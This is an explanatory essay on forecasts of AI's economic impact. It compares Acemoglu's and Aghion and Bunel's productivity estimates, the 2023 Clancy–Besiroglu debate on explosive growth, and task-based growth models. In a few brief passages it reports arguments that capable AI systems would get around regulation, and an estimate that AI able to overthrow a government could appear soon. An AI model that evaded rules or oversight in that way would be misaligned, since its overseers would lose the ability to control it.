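The formula rests on a theorem that the American economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose that answering customers' questions makes up 2% of the economy, and that a new tool cuts the cost of this work by 10%. The economy can now produce what it did before with 0.2% fewer resources, so total factor productivity (TFP) has risen by about 0.2%. Repeating this for every task and adding up the results gives the gain for the whole economy:

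TFP gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

When one task becomes cheaper, other prices change and workers move to other jobs. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) shows why the formula can leave these effects out. In a competitive economy, people and machines are already roughly where they are most useful, so moving a few of them gains very little. The result is also the same whether AI replaces a worker or helps the worker go faster, as long as the cost falls by the same amount.

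The theorem is exact only for small changes, but the error stays modest for fairly large ones. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two earlier forecasts with a 2026 paper by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues. In the 2026 paper's most extreme scenario, multiplying the inputs together gives a TFP gain of 14.4% over six years, and the full model gives 13.4%. The choice of inputs therefore affects the forecast much more than the decision to multiply them instead of running the full model.

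### How Acemoglu reached 0.66%

Acemoglu first estimated the share of work that AI could affect. He used scores from Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues, who had asked GPT-4 to judge how much of each task AI could do, for 19,265 tasks in a US database of occupations. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed if its score was above 50%, and weighted occupations by their total wages. By this measure, 20% of the economy was exposed.

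Firms won't use AI where it costs more than it saves. Maja Svanberg and colleagues found that automation with computer vision, software that interprets images, would save money on 23% of the exposed tasks. Acemoglu applied the 23% to every kind of AI, but warned that this was a significant step and said that no better source existed. Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy.

For the savings, Acemoglu averaged two experiments. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang found that professionals with access to ChatGPT finished short writing tasks 40% faster. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a gain of 14% among customer service staff who used an AI assistant. The average is 27%. A saving on labour reduces only the part of costs that goes to labour, which Acemoglu put at 53.5% in the exposed work. The whole calculation is

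0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

so TFP would be 0.66% higher after ten years than without AI. The draft of April 2024 gave 0.71%, as its abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) shows. A labour share of 57% instead of 53.5% accounts for the difference. Both versions round to 0.7% over the decade.

Acemoglu considered even 0.66% an upper bound, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Success in these tasks is easy to recognise, as in writing code that either runs or doesn't. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is harder, because the right answer depends on the patient's history and often nobody confirms it. Acemoglu classed about 27% of the exposed work as hard and assumed labour savings of 7% there, half the customer service figure. That lowers the total to 0.53%. Acemoglu acknowledges that the 7% is a guess, but it has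 little effect on the comparison with Aghion and Bunel.

Acemoglu's estimates for GDP run from 0.93% to 1.56% over the ten years, depending mostly on how much more firms invest.

### What makes up the gap

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, replaced three of the four inputs and kept the 57% from Acemoglu's draft:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

This is a gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. It is a baseline scenario built from the inputs Aghion and Bunel found most plausible, although they call it their median estimate. Using the lowest value they considered for every input gives 0.07 points a year, almost exactly Acemoglu's result, and using the highest gives 1.24.

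The formula multiplies its inputs, so each input's contribution to the gap depends on the ratio between the two papers' values for it. Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is three times Acemoglu's, and their total is 10.3 times his, so exposure accounts for ln 3 / ln 10.3, or 47%, of the gap.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Share of the gap | Acemoglu's ten-year gain if only this input changes |
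|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% | 2.0% |
| Exposed work where AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% | 1.4% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% | 1.0% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% | 0.7% |
| All four | | | 10.3 | 100% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel took their 60% from an IMF study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues, which looked at the abilities that jobs require rather than at separate tasks. Two task-based studies had put exposure at just under 20%. The IMF figure also measures a share of tasks, so Aghion and Bunel had to assume that the share of GDP would be similar.

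Part of this difference comes from how Acemoglu interpreted a score. Eloundou and colleagues sorted tasks into five categories and gave each category a score. Tasks of which AI could do between 50% and 90% received 0.5. Acemoglu read this as 50% of the work, so these tasks fell just short of the cut-off and counted as unexposed. Arnon (2025) applied the original definitions to the same data in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, the Penn Wharton forecast, and found that 40% of the economy was exposed. Putting 40% into Acemoglu's calculation doubles the result to 1.3%. This difference in interpretation accounts for about 30% of the entire gap between the two forecasts, and a reader can settle it by checking the category definitions. A cautious forecaster could still exclude tasks that AI can only partly do, but would need a separate reason.

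The disagreement about how many tasks are worth automating is harder to resolve. Svanberg and colleagues' 23% is based on costs at the time of their study. Aghion and Bunel objected that using it for a ten-year forecast assumes that AI won't get any cheaper. Using an estimate that computing costs had been falling by 22% a year, they concluded from Svanberg and colleagues' projections that about half of the exposed tasks would be worth automating within ten years. Acemoglu knew of the same estimate but left it out of the main calculation, because a firm that automates a task also pays for programming and data, which don't get cheaper at the same rate as chips. If total costs fell by 10% a year, about 30% of the tasks would be worth automating. Acemoglu's point about the other costs is sound, but it supports assuming that total costs will fall more slowly, not that they won't fall at all.

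To estimate savings, Aghion and Bunel added a third experiment, in which programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a task 56% faster. Acemoglu had left it out of the baseline because the task was narrow and the assistant had been trained on a lot of similar code. Aghion and Bunel also used a higher figure for customer service, where the gain rose from 14% in the first month to about 25% after three months. Later evidence supports Acemoglu's estimate of savings. Arnon collected seven studies with gains ranging from under 10% to 56% and averaging about 25%.

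### AI as the next electricity or the next computer

Aghion and Bunel made a second forecast, without the formula. They compared the average growth of productivity, measured as output per unit of labour, in the years before each earlier wave of technology with its growth during the wave. They then assumed that AI would speed up productivity growth by the same amount.

| Wave | Before | During | After | Gain |
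|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, Europe | 1.8% (1899–1913) | 3.1% (1921–1932) | 1.4% (1933–1938) | 1.3 points |
| Digital technology, US | 1.4% (1984–1995) | 2.2% (1996–2007) | 1.0% (2008–2017) | 0.8 points |

This gives a range of 0.8 to 1.3 points a year for labour productivity growth. The formula's 0.68 points measure TFP growth, which Aghion and Bunel's factor of about 1.5 converts to roughly 1.0 point of labour productivity growth. The two methods therefore agree quite well, although they use entirely different evidence.

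The historical figures are simple differences between two periods, so they include the effects of everything else that changed, not just the new technology. Aghion and Bunel left out 1914 to 1920 to avoid the First World War and the recovery from it, but the electricity period still includes the start of the Great Depression. The results also depend on the baseline years. If growth were measured against the years after each wave instead of the years before, the gains would be 1.7 points for electricity and 1.2 for digital technology.

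Timing is a more serious difficulty. Electricity raised productivity only about thirty years after its invention. Early factories ran all their machines from one rotating shaft, and the first owners to buy electric motors used them to turn the same shaft. The gains arrived in the 1910s, once each machine had its own small motor and owners could arrange the machines to suit the work. Aghion and Bunel expect a similar delay for AI. They count from the 1990s, when machine learning began to replace hand-written rules, and conclude that the gains are due in the next few years.

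Someone who starts counting with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would expect the gains from AI in the 2050s. Acemoglu also uses the history of diffusion, but to argue for a low ten-year forecast. He cites a model in which digital technology brings little gain for at least 20 years. His 2026 essay, published in Chinese by Huxiu as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化*, compares AI with electricity and speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking already recognised words with 95% accuracy in 1997, but consumers got almost no benefit from it for the next two decades because of company takeovers, compatibility problems and products that didn't suit the market. So economists on both sides use electricity as a reference class, but they disagree about when AI's equivalent of the 1920s begins, which the historical record can't settle.

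Economists also disagree about how long such gains last. Aghion and Bunel treat the gain from AI in producing goods and services as a one-time increase in the level of productivity. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) contrast the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only while it was spreading, with the electric dynamo, which led to further inventions for decades, and the microscope, which gave scientists a new way to make discoveries. If AI resembles the dynamo or the microscope, a ten-year forecast of a one-time gain leaves out much of its effect.

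### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu names four ways AI could raise productivity. It could take over tasks, help workers with the tasks they keep, improve work that machines already do, or make new tasks and products possible. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly starts from this list, because the 0.66% covers only the first two. Acemoglu leaves out improvements to work that machines already do because AI affects different tasks from those that robots and older software took over.

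New tasks and products are a larger omission, since they accounted for much of the benefit of electricity and the internet. Acemoglu agrees but says that nobody has good data on them and that AI companies are concentrating on automation and advertising. Some new products may also do harm. In a speculative example, Acemoglu calculates that manipulative uses of AI, such as addictive social media, could add 2% to GDP while leaving people as much worse off as a 0.72% cut in their consumption would.

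Neither forecast includes faster research. Acemoglu thinks large advances of this kind are unlikely within ten years. In a newspaper article, Aghion, Bunel and Jaravel call the 0.68 a lower bound because it leaves out AI's potential to produce ideas. That description is too strong, because the figure also leaves out an obstacle they mention, the control that a few large technology companies already have over the supply of data and computing power. Aghion and Bunel partly blame such companies for the fall in productivity growth after the digital wave.

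The most common objection is that these forecasts hold AI's capabilities fixed. The experiments used to estimate the savings tested products from 2023 or earlier, including a version of GitHub Copilot based on GPT-3. Aghion and Bunel let AI become cheaper over the decade but not more capable, and they keep their 60% and 40% figures constant. The exposure scores are at least partly an exception, because Eloundou and colleagues also counted tasks that AI could do with software that nobody had yet built.

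A forecaster can use the formula for better AI by changing the inputs. The extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues assumes that AI affects half of all tasks, that firms use it in 60% of the cases where it could help, and that it more than doubles productivity there. This yields about 2.1 points a year to 2030, which is 30 times Acemoglu's figure. But the formula's result is capped when the savings are a percentage of labour costs, as in the two 2024 papers. If AI did all human work for free, the exposed share, the profitable share and the saving would each be 100%, and the result would equal labour's share of costs, which is 57%. TFP would then be 57% higher after ten years, or about 4.6% a year. The theorem isn't reliable for changes that large, but the calculation shows why no choice of inputs can produce growth of 30% a year. Forecasts that high have to assume that AI speeds up research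 or adds to the workforce.

Acemoglu defends the narrow approach by arguing that observed savings constrain a forecast. Anyone who predicts a much larger gain has to say which tasks will change and how much cheaper they will become. Acemoglu went through the economy this way in a Fortune article (2024), judging that construction, cleaning and most manual work are out of reach for now, as are jobs with a central social element, such as psychiatry. Doctors could benefit, but only from much more reliable models. A ten-year limit also makes it easier to argue that firms will still be using AI mainly for existing work, but ten years is a long time to hold a fast-changing technology constant. The IMF's economists used Acemoglu's formula for Europe but stopped at five years, according to Cunningham, because it can't capture longer-term transformation.

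### Later estimates and outdated inputs

Economists who have since used the formula, or a similar one, have mostly produced forecasts between the two from 2024. Arnon kept the 23%, doubled the exposure to 40% and started with savings of 25%, which rise to 40% over the coming decades. The result is still only 0.15 points a year to 2035, because Arnon added a term for the speed of adoption. That term is based on personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing, each of which 40% to 50% of workers used at work ten years after it reached the mass market. Arnon's forecast therefore also depends on a reference class, which affects the timing of the gains but not their eventual size.

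The OECD's economists apply the approach separately to each industry, so they can include two effects that the simple product misses. Cheaper legal or software services also lower costs for the firms that buy them, which raises the total gain. But spending can shift towards industries that AI barely improves, such as personal care, which lowers it. In *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to US TFP growth. By December 2025 they had raised this to between 0.3 and 0.9 points, according to a later abstract quoted in full on a Japanese economics blog (himaginary, 2025, *奇跡か伝説か?*).

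They and a further co-author extended the method to other countries in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*. In countries where a lot of work is exposed to AI, such as the US and Britain, they expect AI to add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, depending mainly on how fast firms adopt it. For Italy and Japan the range is 0.2 to 0.8, according to SUERF's summary of the work, published under the same title. The OECD's *AI meets trade* (2026) partly addresses the objection that AI's abilities are treated as fixed, since its scenarios vary what AI can do as well as how quickly it spreads.

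The highest of these estimates, 0.7 to 1.8 points a year, comes from the AI company Anthropic, which used records of how people work with its Claude models. In *AI Economics*, adhikars11 (2026) contrasts this range with Acemoglu's result from the same framework. Usage records show what people do with recent models, which the older experiments can't. But people choose to use Claude where it helps them, so the savings in those records are probably larger than they would be across all exposed work.

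Acemoglu has hardly changed the forecast. Interviewed by Lichtenberg (2026) for *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Acemoglu gave figures of about 0.55% for TFP and 5% for the share of tasks. The ten years now end in 2036 instead of 2034, so two more years of AI progress have added almost nothing. Acemoglu's reason is that most of the evidence still comes from easy, well-defined tasks. Acemoglu added that very large gains from automation would require something close to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly everything people can), and that current models aren't near it. Someone who expects such AI by the early 2030s could therefore accept Acemoglu's formula but reject all of the inputs.

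AI progress up to late 2026 has made some of those inputs more clearly outdated than others, the savings most of all. The early experiments measured how much faster people worked when a program suggested text or code to them, whereas current systems carry out many programming tasks from start to finish. The 23% is also outdated because it describes image recognition at the prices of the time. Acemoglu's supporting evidence on adoption, that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, predates ChatGPT. By late 2024, 26% of American workers were using generative AI at work, according to a survey that Arnon cites. The 20% for exposure was too low from the start if Arnon's reading of the categories is right.

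Better models aren't enough to show that the forecast is too low, because the formula counts only savings that firms actually make. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve found that adoption was growing rapidly but that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They judged that AI had so far had little effect on national productivity, and that the recent pickup in productivity growth had mostly older causes. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (March 2026), however, the economist Alex Imas saw signs of gains from AI in a large upward revision to the official figures.

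## The 2023 debate between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu

Forecasts of 30% growth depend on AI adding to the workforce and speeding up research, which Acemoglu's formula leaves out. In *The Great Inflection*, published in the magazine Asterisk in June 2023, Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated what such AI would do to the economy. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, was then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy. Besiroglu was a research scientist at MIT and associate director of Epoch AI. Both knew the growth literature well and agreed about most of it, but they gave very different probabilities.

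Besiroglu asked what would happen once AI advanced beyond chatbots like GPT-4 and could do most or all of the tasks that people do, including running companies, designing experiments and directing films. He put the chance of such AI arriving this century at about 80%. He defined explosive growth as growth at ten or more times the yearly rate of the past hundred years, lasting ten years or longer, and Clancy accepted this definition. Assuming that such AI exists, Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65% chance. Clancy gave it 10% to 20%, and expected that if it did happen, growth would probably be close to the minimum.

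Clancy took the definition to mean income per person growing by 20% a year instead of 2%. Ten years of that would bring as much progress as about 90 years at 2%, a span in which the world once went from covered wagons to rockets. Multiplying Besiroglu's two probabilities gives a 52% chance of explosive growth this century if the AI comes early enough. Clancy gave no probability that it would come at all.

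### The past cases each side started from

Besiroglu began by pointing out that growth sped up after the invention of farming and again after the Industrial Revolution, so an acceleration on this scale is, he said, "something of a historical norm". Growth has also exceeded 10% in China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea. He used these precedents to argue against starting from a very low prior, and wanted to judge the arguments about AI on their merits.

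Clancy agreed that all of this was a reason to give explosive growth some chance. But economists don't usually attribute any of those episodes to a sudden influx of intelligence. He preferred to compare AI with electricity, modern chemistry and computers. Each transformed daily life, yet their effects are hard to see on a chart of US growth, which has stayed near 2% for more than a century. The East Asian cases are also weak evidence for Besiroglu's position, because those countries were catching up with richer ones.

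### How AI workers could make growth accelerate

Clancy then asked what makes AI different from electricity. Besiroglu's answer was the loop between population and ideas that Davidson had also relied on. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, worked it out in more detail. (Ege Erdil was a colleague at Epoch AI.)

Doubling an economy's workers, machines and buildings more than doubles its output, because the extra people and equipment also produce ideas that everyone can use. The size of the extra gain depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Erdil and Besiroglu took an estimate from US data by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It implies that doubling the resources for research eventually multiplies productivity by 2^0.32, which is about 1.25. Doubling everything then multiplies output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. More generally, suppose that doubling the physical inputs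 multiplies output by 2^*β* when ideas stay the same, and that the new ideas multiply it by a further 2^*r*. Output more than doubles whenever

*β* + *r* > 1

With *r* at 0.32, *β* only has to exceed 0.68. The argument can therefore tolerate some inputs, such as land, that nobody can double.

For growth to accelerate, the economy must also be able to keep doubling its inputs. Labour is the obstacle. A firm can turn its profits into more machines, but a country can't turn its output into more people at will, and biology limits population growth to a few per cent a year. Economists call such an input non-accumulable. Labour remained non-accumulable after electricity and computers because neither could fully replace a worker, and Besiroglu thought this explained why growth didn't speed up. An AI system that can do a person's job runs on chips, so the economy could add labour by buying more of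 them.

To see the difference, suppose an economy's machines are worth 400 and produce 100 a year, and the economy always invests a fifth of its output. In the first year it invests 20, so the stock of machines grows by 5%. Growth after that depends on what the investment can buy.

| What investment adds to | Growth of the stock at the start | After the stock has doubled | After it has doubled again |
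|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, with a fixed number of human workers | 5% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| Machines and AI workers | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Machines, AI workers and ideas | 5% | 6.2% | 7.8% |

The first row uses Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% weight for machines in production, so doubling the machines raises output by only 23%. All three rows leave out wear and tear, and the last assumes that research keeps up. In that row, each doubling raises the growth rate by a quarter. Growth therefore accelerates, but slowly, and the stock would take about 50 years to reach growth of 30% a year.

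To get there sooner, AI workers have to be cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu made a separate calculation to find out how cheap, using a model with no new ideas at all. In that model, growth exceeds 30% a year if one AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

where *s* is the share of output that the economy invests. They assumed that an AI worker needs as much computation as a human brain, for which they used a best guess of 10^15 operations a second. At the chip prices of the time, that cost about $15,000. If the economy invests 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country, the limit is also about $15,000, so the condition only just holds.

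The result depends heavily on the guess about how much computation the brain does. If the brain does 10^16 operations a second, an AI worker costs $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produces. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would then look unlikely at 2023 prices. They add that chip prices were halving about every two and a half years, a rate at which they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. But the calculation leaves out the robots that physical work requires and the higher prices that chipmakers could charge if everyone wanted AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu say they don't strongly endorse its conclusions.

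### Clancy's objections and Besiroglu's replies

Clancy agreed that the models imply all this, but he doubted that AI would end the economy's dependence on people any time soon. He described a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which progress requires many tasks and the slowest ones hold up the rest. Suppose that inventors automate 1% of the tasks each year, and that the remaining tasks each need 1% more work because ideas are getting harder to find. Workers whose tasks are automated can move to the remaining ones, so the two effects cancel and growth stays at 2%. Clancy thought this fitted the twentieth century well. Machines took over from dockworkers, assembly workers and clerks who did calculations by hand, and growth stayed the same.

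Besiroglu replied that each of those machines automated a small part of production and required firms to make expensive changes around it. AI that can do whatever a person can do could take over many tasks at once. Earlier automation also depended on engineers' ingenuity, whereas AI improves with computing power, which investors can buy. He estimated that even if people still did a quarter of all tasks, automating the rest could multiply output by 10 to 100. He also said the computing power used to train AI had grown 100-million-fold in a decade, but Clancy pointed out that this hadn't sped up economic growth either.

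Whether growth counts as explosive depends on how long automation takes. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, world output rises 10,000-fold, which works out to 12% growth a year if spread evenly over 80 years and 30% if spread over 35. They thought the transition could take at most about 30 to 40 years, so their slow case is at the threshold for explosive growth. But they expected growth to be fastest towards the end, because automating the last few tasks removes the last bottlenecks.

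Clancy's main explanation for a slow transition was "a billion little bottlenecks". One is that experiments take time. Crops have to grow, diseases have to progress, and engineers have to build a rocket before they can learn from its failure. Besiroglu replied that a much richer economy could afford to waste money launching tens or hundreds of different rockets at about the same time. He added that researchers could design experiments better and replace some of them with simulations. He had no past case to support this reply. It rests on imagining a thousand times as much thought going into research, a number he called illustrative.

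Clancy listed regulations that would slow AI down however capable it became. Builders need planning permission, drug companies have to run clinical trials, and doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences. He expected governments to update such rules, but slowly. Besiroglu answered that the cost of training a given AI system was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate it becomes about 10,000 times cheaper in ten years, and hobbyists could then train systems that only the largest companies could afford in 2023. He conceded that regulation had arguably held back nuclear power and human genetic engineering, but thought AI would be worth so much more that people would remove the rules or get around them.

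Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI regulation to work more like nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite England's attempt to keep its industrial technology to itself. From the 1780s to the 1840s, it banned skilled workers from emigrating and firms from exporting certain machines, but smugglers got both out, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. This is good evidence that valuable technology crosses borders. But the rules Clancy has in mind mostly govern who may use a technology within a country, and making AI cheaper to train doesn't remove rules such as medical licensing.

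Clancy also expected people to keep paying for things done by other people. They attend concerts although they can listen to the best performances ever recorded, and many prefer a classroom to an online course. Besiroglu didn't respond to this point in Asterisk, but he and Erdil did in their paper. They note that people still pay to watch humans play chess, although computers have long played better. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that such preferences cover 5% to 10% of tasks, which would still let output rise by a factor of thousands. They add that world output has grown about that much since the Industrial Revolution, so anyone who had relied on this objection earlier would have forecast badly. If 25% of tasks are reserved for humans and consumers are less willing to accept substitutes, the gain shrinks to a factor of eight. Over ten years that is 23% growth a year, which meets the definition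 of explosive growth in Asterisk but falls short of the 30% that Erdil and Besiroglu require.

Besiroglu found the objection about raw materials the weakest. He said its proponents would have to name a resource that the economy can't do without, that better technology can't replace, and whose supply nobody could increase about tenfold. The paper is more cautious and starts with an outside view. Growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era, and one new limit, slow population growth, has appeared in that time. A version of Laplace's rule then gives a 40% chance that another limit will appear before growth speeds up tenfold again. Erdil and Besiroglu lower this estimate after looking at the most likely limits. For example, cities and other built-up areas cover only about 1.5% of habitable land. For machines and buildings, they again cite China, which has grown by about 10% a year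 for long periods and by about 15% in its best years. Explosive growth would require only double that 15% rate.

### Why neither persuaded the other

Clancy argued that materials would hold back some industries, and that regulation, data or time would hold back others. He didn't claim that any one of these obstacles would be enough on its own. A few industries might meet no obstacle and improve explosively. But if people don't want much more of what those industries sell, prices will collapse and the industries will make up a smaller share of GDP.

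Erdil and Besiroglu judged each of nine objections "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. The chance that at least one of them does also depends on how correlated they are. Suppose each has a 20% chance of preventing explosive growth. If they are independent, the chance that none of them does is only 13%, which is within Clancy's range. That chance rises to 80% if either all nine prevent it or none do. Two people could therefore agree on the probability of each objection and still disagree as much as Clancy and Besiroglu did.

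Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are connected, mainly because they depend on how much a large increase in intelligence can achieve. If it can achieve a lot, AI systems will find ways around regulation, slow experiments and scarce materials. Clancy doubted that "the tools of pure reason", in this case growth models and some loosely relevant history, could be used to learn much about a world so different from the present one. The same doubt made him sceptical that AI would transform the economy, since AI would be applying more of the same kind of reasoning. How much intelligence can achieve was probably their most fundamental disagreement, and neither had a way to test it.

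Besiroglu called the assumptions behind Clancy's argument bold and "implausible-seeming", and asked how anyone could be so confident that automation would be neither fast nor complete. Clancy thought that many of Besiroglu's replies were speculative. He said that the unknowns could turn out in a way that leads to explosive growth, but he suspected that most of the ways they could turn out would not. He also pointed out that some replies about regulation were circular, because they assumed that AI would already be powerful enough to change politics.

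Besiroglu ended by saying that a reasonable probability lies between 25% and 75%. In their paper, he and Erdil settle on "about as likely as not" and call anything under 20% unreasonably low. Nearly all of Clancy's range falls below that threshold. Clancy didn't revise his number, but he suggested that they meet again once income per person has tripled, which would take 56 years at 2% growth and six years at 20%.

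### Besiroglu's explanation of the divide

By October 2025 Besiroglu was running Mechanize, which he and Erdil had founded to automate all work. That month he gave a seminar at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab on why economists and AI researchers disagree. According to almamater.at's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*, a student-run report of the event, he said economists are cautious for three reasons. They extrapolate from the steady growth since the Second World War, distrust claims about abilities nobody has yet observed, and usually study what happens when an existing technology gets cheaper rather than when a new kind of ability appears. Besiroglu countered that the case for fast growth can be just as concrete. He argued that a chip that matches the brain's computing power costs about $50,000 and, with software as efficient as the brain, could earn that back within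 a year.

To show how wide the gap was, he cited a survey of leading growth economists, including Angus Deaton, Chad Jones and Robert Gordon. They expected growth of about 2% a year over the coming century, and most gave a 90% range of 1% to 4%. He contrasted them with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a 40% chance that a Dyson sphere, a vast structure around a star that captures its energy, would exist by 2040.

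almamater.at doesn't name the survey, but it is probably the one that *PNAS* published in 2018 and Davidson used. Its average forecast was also about 2%, and its standard deviation puts the top of a 90% range at about 3.9%. The other candidate, the survey behind the social cost of carbon projections, had a much lower median for the long run.

If this is right, the contrast exaggerates the disagreement. The *PNAS* survey didn't mention AI, whereas Christiano was thinking about a world with very advanced AI. The exchange in *Asterisk* is a fairer comparison because Clancy and Besiroglu assumed the same AI. Their estimates were still far apart, at 65% and 10% to 20%.

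Besiroglu had a financial interest in automation by the time of the seminar, but that doesn't explain the forecast he made in 2023, two years before he founded the company. He may well have founded it because he believed the forecast. The two sides also shared a funder, since Open Philanthropy employed Clancy and supported Erdil and Besiroglu's paper.

### Where this side stands in late 2026

Besiroglu and Erdil now both work at Google DeepMind. In August, Dina (2026) reported in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Google finished hiring Mechanize's staff in September, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

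Erdil and Besiroglu have been more cautious about AI progress than many AI researchers. In 2025 Erdil told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in Mechanize, that AI could do all remote work by about 2045. Besiroglu's estimate was about five years earlier. Neither expected an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Besiroglu compared the term to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", because that revolution also needed changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Clancy could have used the same comparison to argue that such changes take a long time. Patel nevertheless described Erdil and Besiroglu as convinced that explosive growth was coming, a stronger view than the even odds in their paper.

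Erdil has since moved towards earlier dates. On 27 November 2026, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought him together with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI would improve itself by many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of chips. Kokotajlo put this above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. His previous date of 2045 left out physical work, so if the new one includes it, his view has changed by more than the five-year difference suggests.

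He also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In 2025 Besiroglu had said that an AI finishing an unfamiliar Steam game would substantially change his mind about how soon AI would match people. The robot forecast is more relevant to the argument with Clancy, because physical work came first on Clancy's list of bottlenecks.

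Others in this group expect much faster progress. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from two weeks before the debate, reports Christiano's estimate of a one in three chance that, unless developers slow down, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. These are all forecasts of what AI will be able to do, which doesn't automatically lead to growth. Clancy could accept Erdil's date of 2040 and still give explosive growth only a 10% to 20% chance, because that estimate already assumed the AI would arrive.

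## Three growth models of 2025 and 2026

Clancy expected the tasks that AI can't do to hold back the rest of the economy, while Besiroglu expected the tasks it can do to matter more. Three recent growth models put numbers on this disagreement. The first is Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025). *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) projects the future from the automation of the past 70 years. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for the Anthropic Institute, presents three scenarios up to 2030. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, co-wrote both 2026 papers.

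All three models assume that no amount of one kind of work can fully make up for a lack of another. Even so, their results range from 2.5% annual growth in 2075 to 23% in 2027.

### How the remaining tasks limit output

A task-based production function describes an economy as a long list of tasks, each of which either machines or people can do. Jones and Tonetti write the amount of a task that gets done as

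*y* = *aK* + *bL*

where *K* is the machines and *L* the workers assigned to the task, and *a* and *b* are how productive they are at it. Firms use whichever is cheaper. Total output combines all the tasks:

*Y* = (Σ *w* *y*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1))

The weights *w* add up to one. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one task can replace another. If *σ* is one half, a 10% fall in the price of a task leads the economy to use only about 5% more of it relative to other tasks. When *σ* is below one, every task is essential, and economists call the scarcest ones weak links or bottlenecks.

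With *σ* at one half, the exponent (*σ*−1)/*σ* is −1, which makes the formula easy to work with. Suppose that *y* starts at 1 for every task, and that AI then makes a share *s* of the tasks *x* times as productive. Output becomes

*Y* = 1/(*s*/*x* + (1 − *s*))

The average speed of a journey follows the same formula. A driver who could cover half the route instantly would still need the usual time for the other half, so the average speed would only double.

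| Share of tasks that AI improves | Output if they become 10 times as productive | 100 times | Without limit | Yearly growth from the unlimited case, over 10 years | Over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times | 7.2% | 2.3% |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 17 times | 20 times | 35% | 10.5% |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times | 58% | 17% |

These gains are one-time increases in the level of output, and they add to the usual growth rate while they occur. If productivity in half of all tasks becomes unlimited over 30 years, the growth rate roughly doubles during that period. Growth of 30% a year requires AI to take over nearly all tasks within about a decade.

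The formula assumes that every worker stays in the same task. If workers moved from the automated half of tasks to the other half, each remaining task would have twice as many workers, and output would quadruple instead of doubling. With 95% of tasks automated, output would rise 400-fold instead of 20-fold. Besiroglu had estimated that automating three quarters of all tasks could multiply output by 10 to 100. At an elasticity of one half, the gain is fourfold if workers stay where they are and 16-fold if they all move.

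The elasticity matters just as much. For any *σ* below one, unlimited productivity in a share *s* of tasks multiplies output by (1/(1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)), again with workers staying in place. The three models use different values:

| Model | Elasticity | Gain from half of tasks | Gain from 95% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 | 1.3 times | 3.6 times |
| Korinek and colleagues | 0.5 | 2 times | 20 times |
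| *GATE* | About 0.6 | 2.9 times | 100 times |

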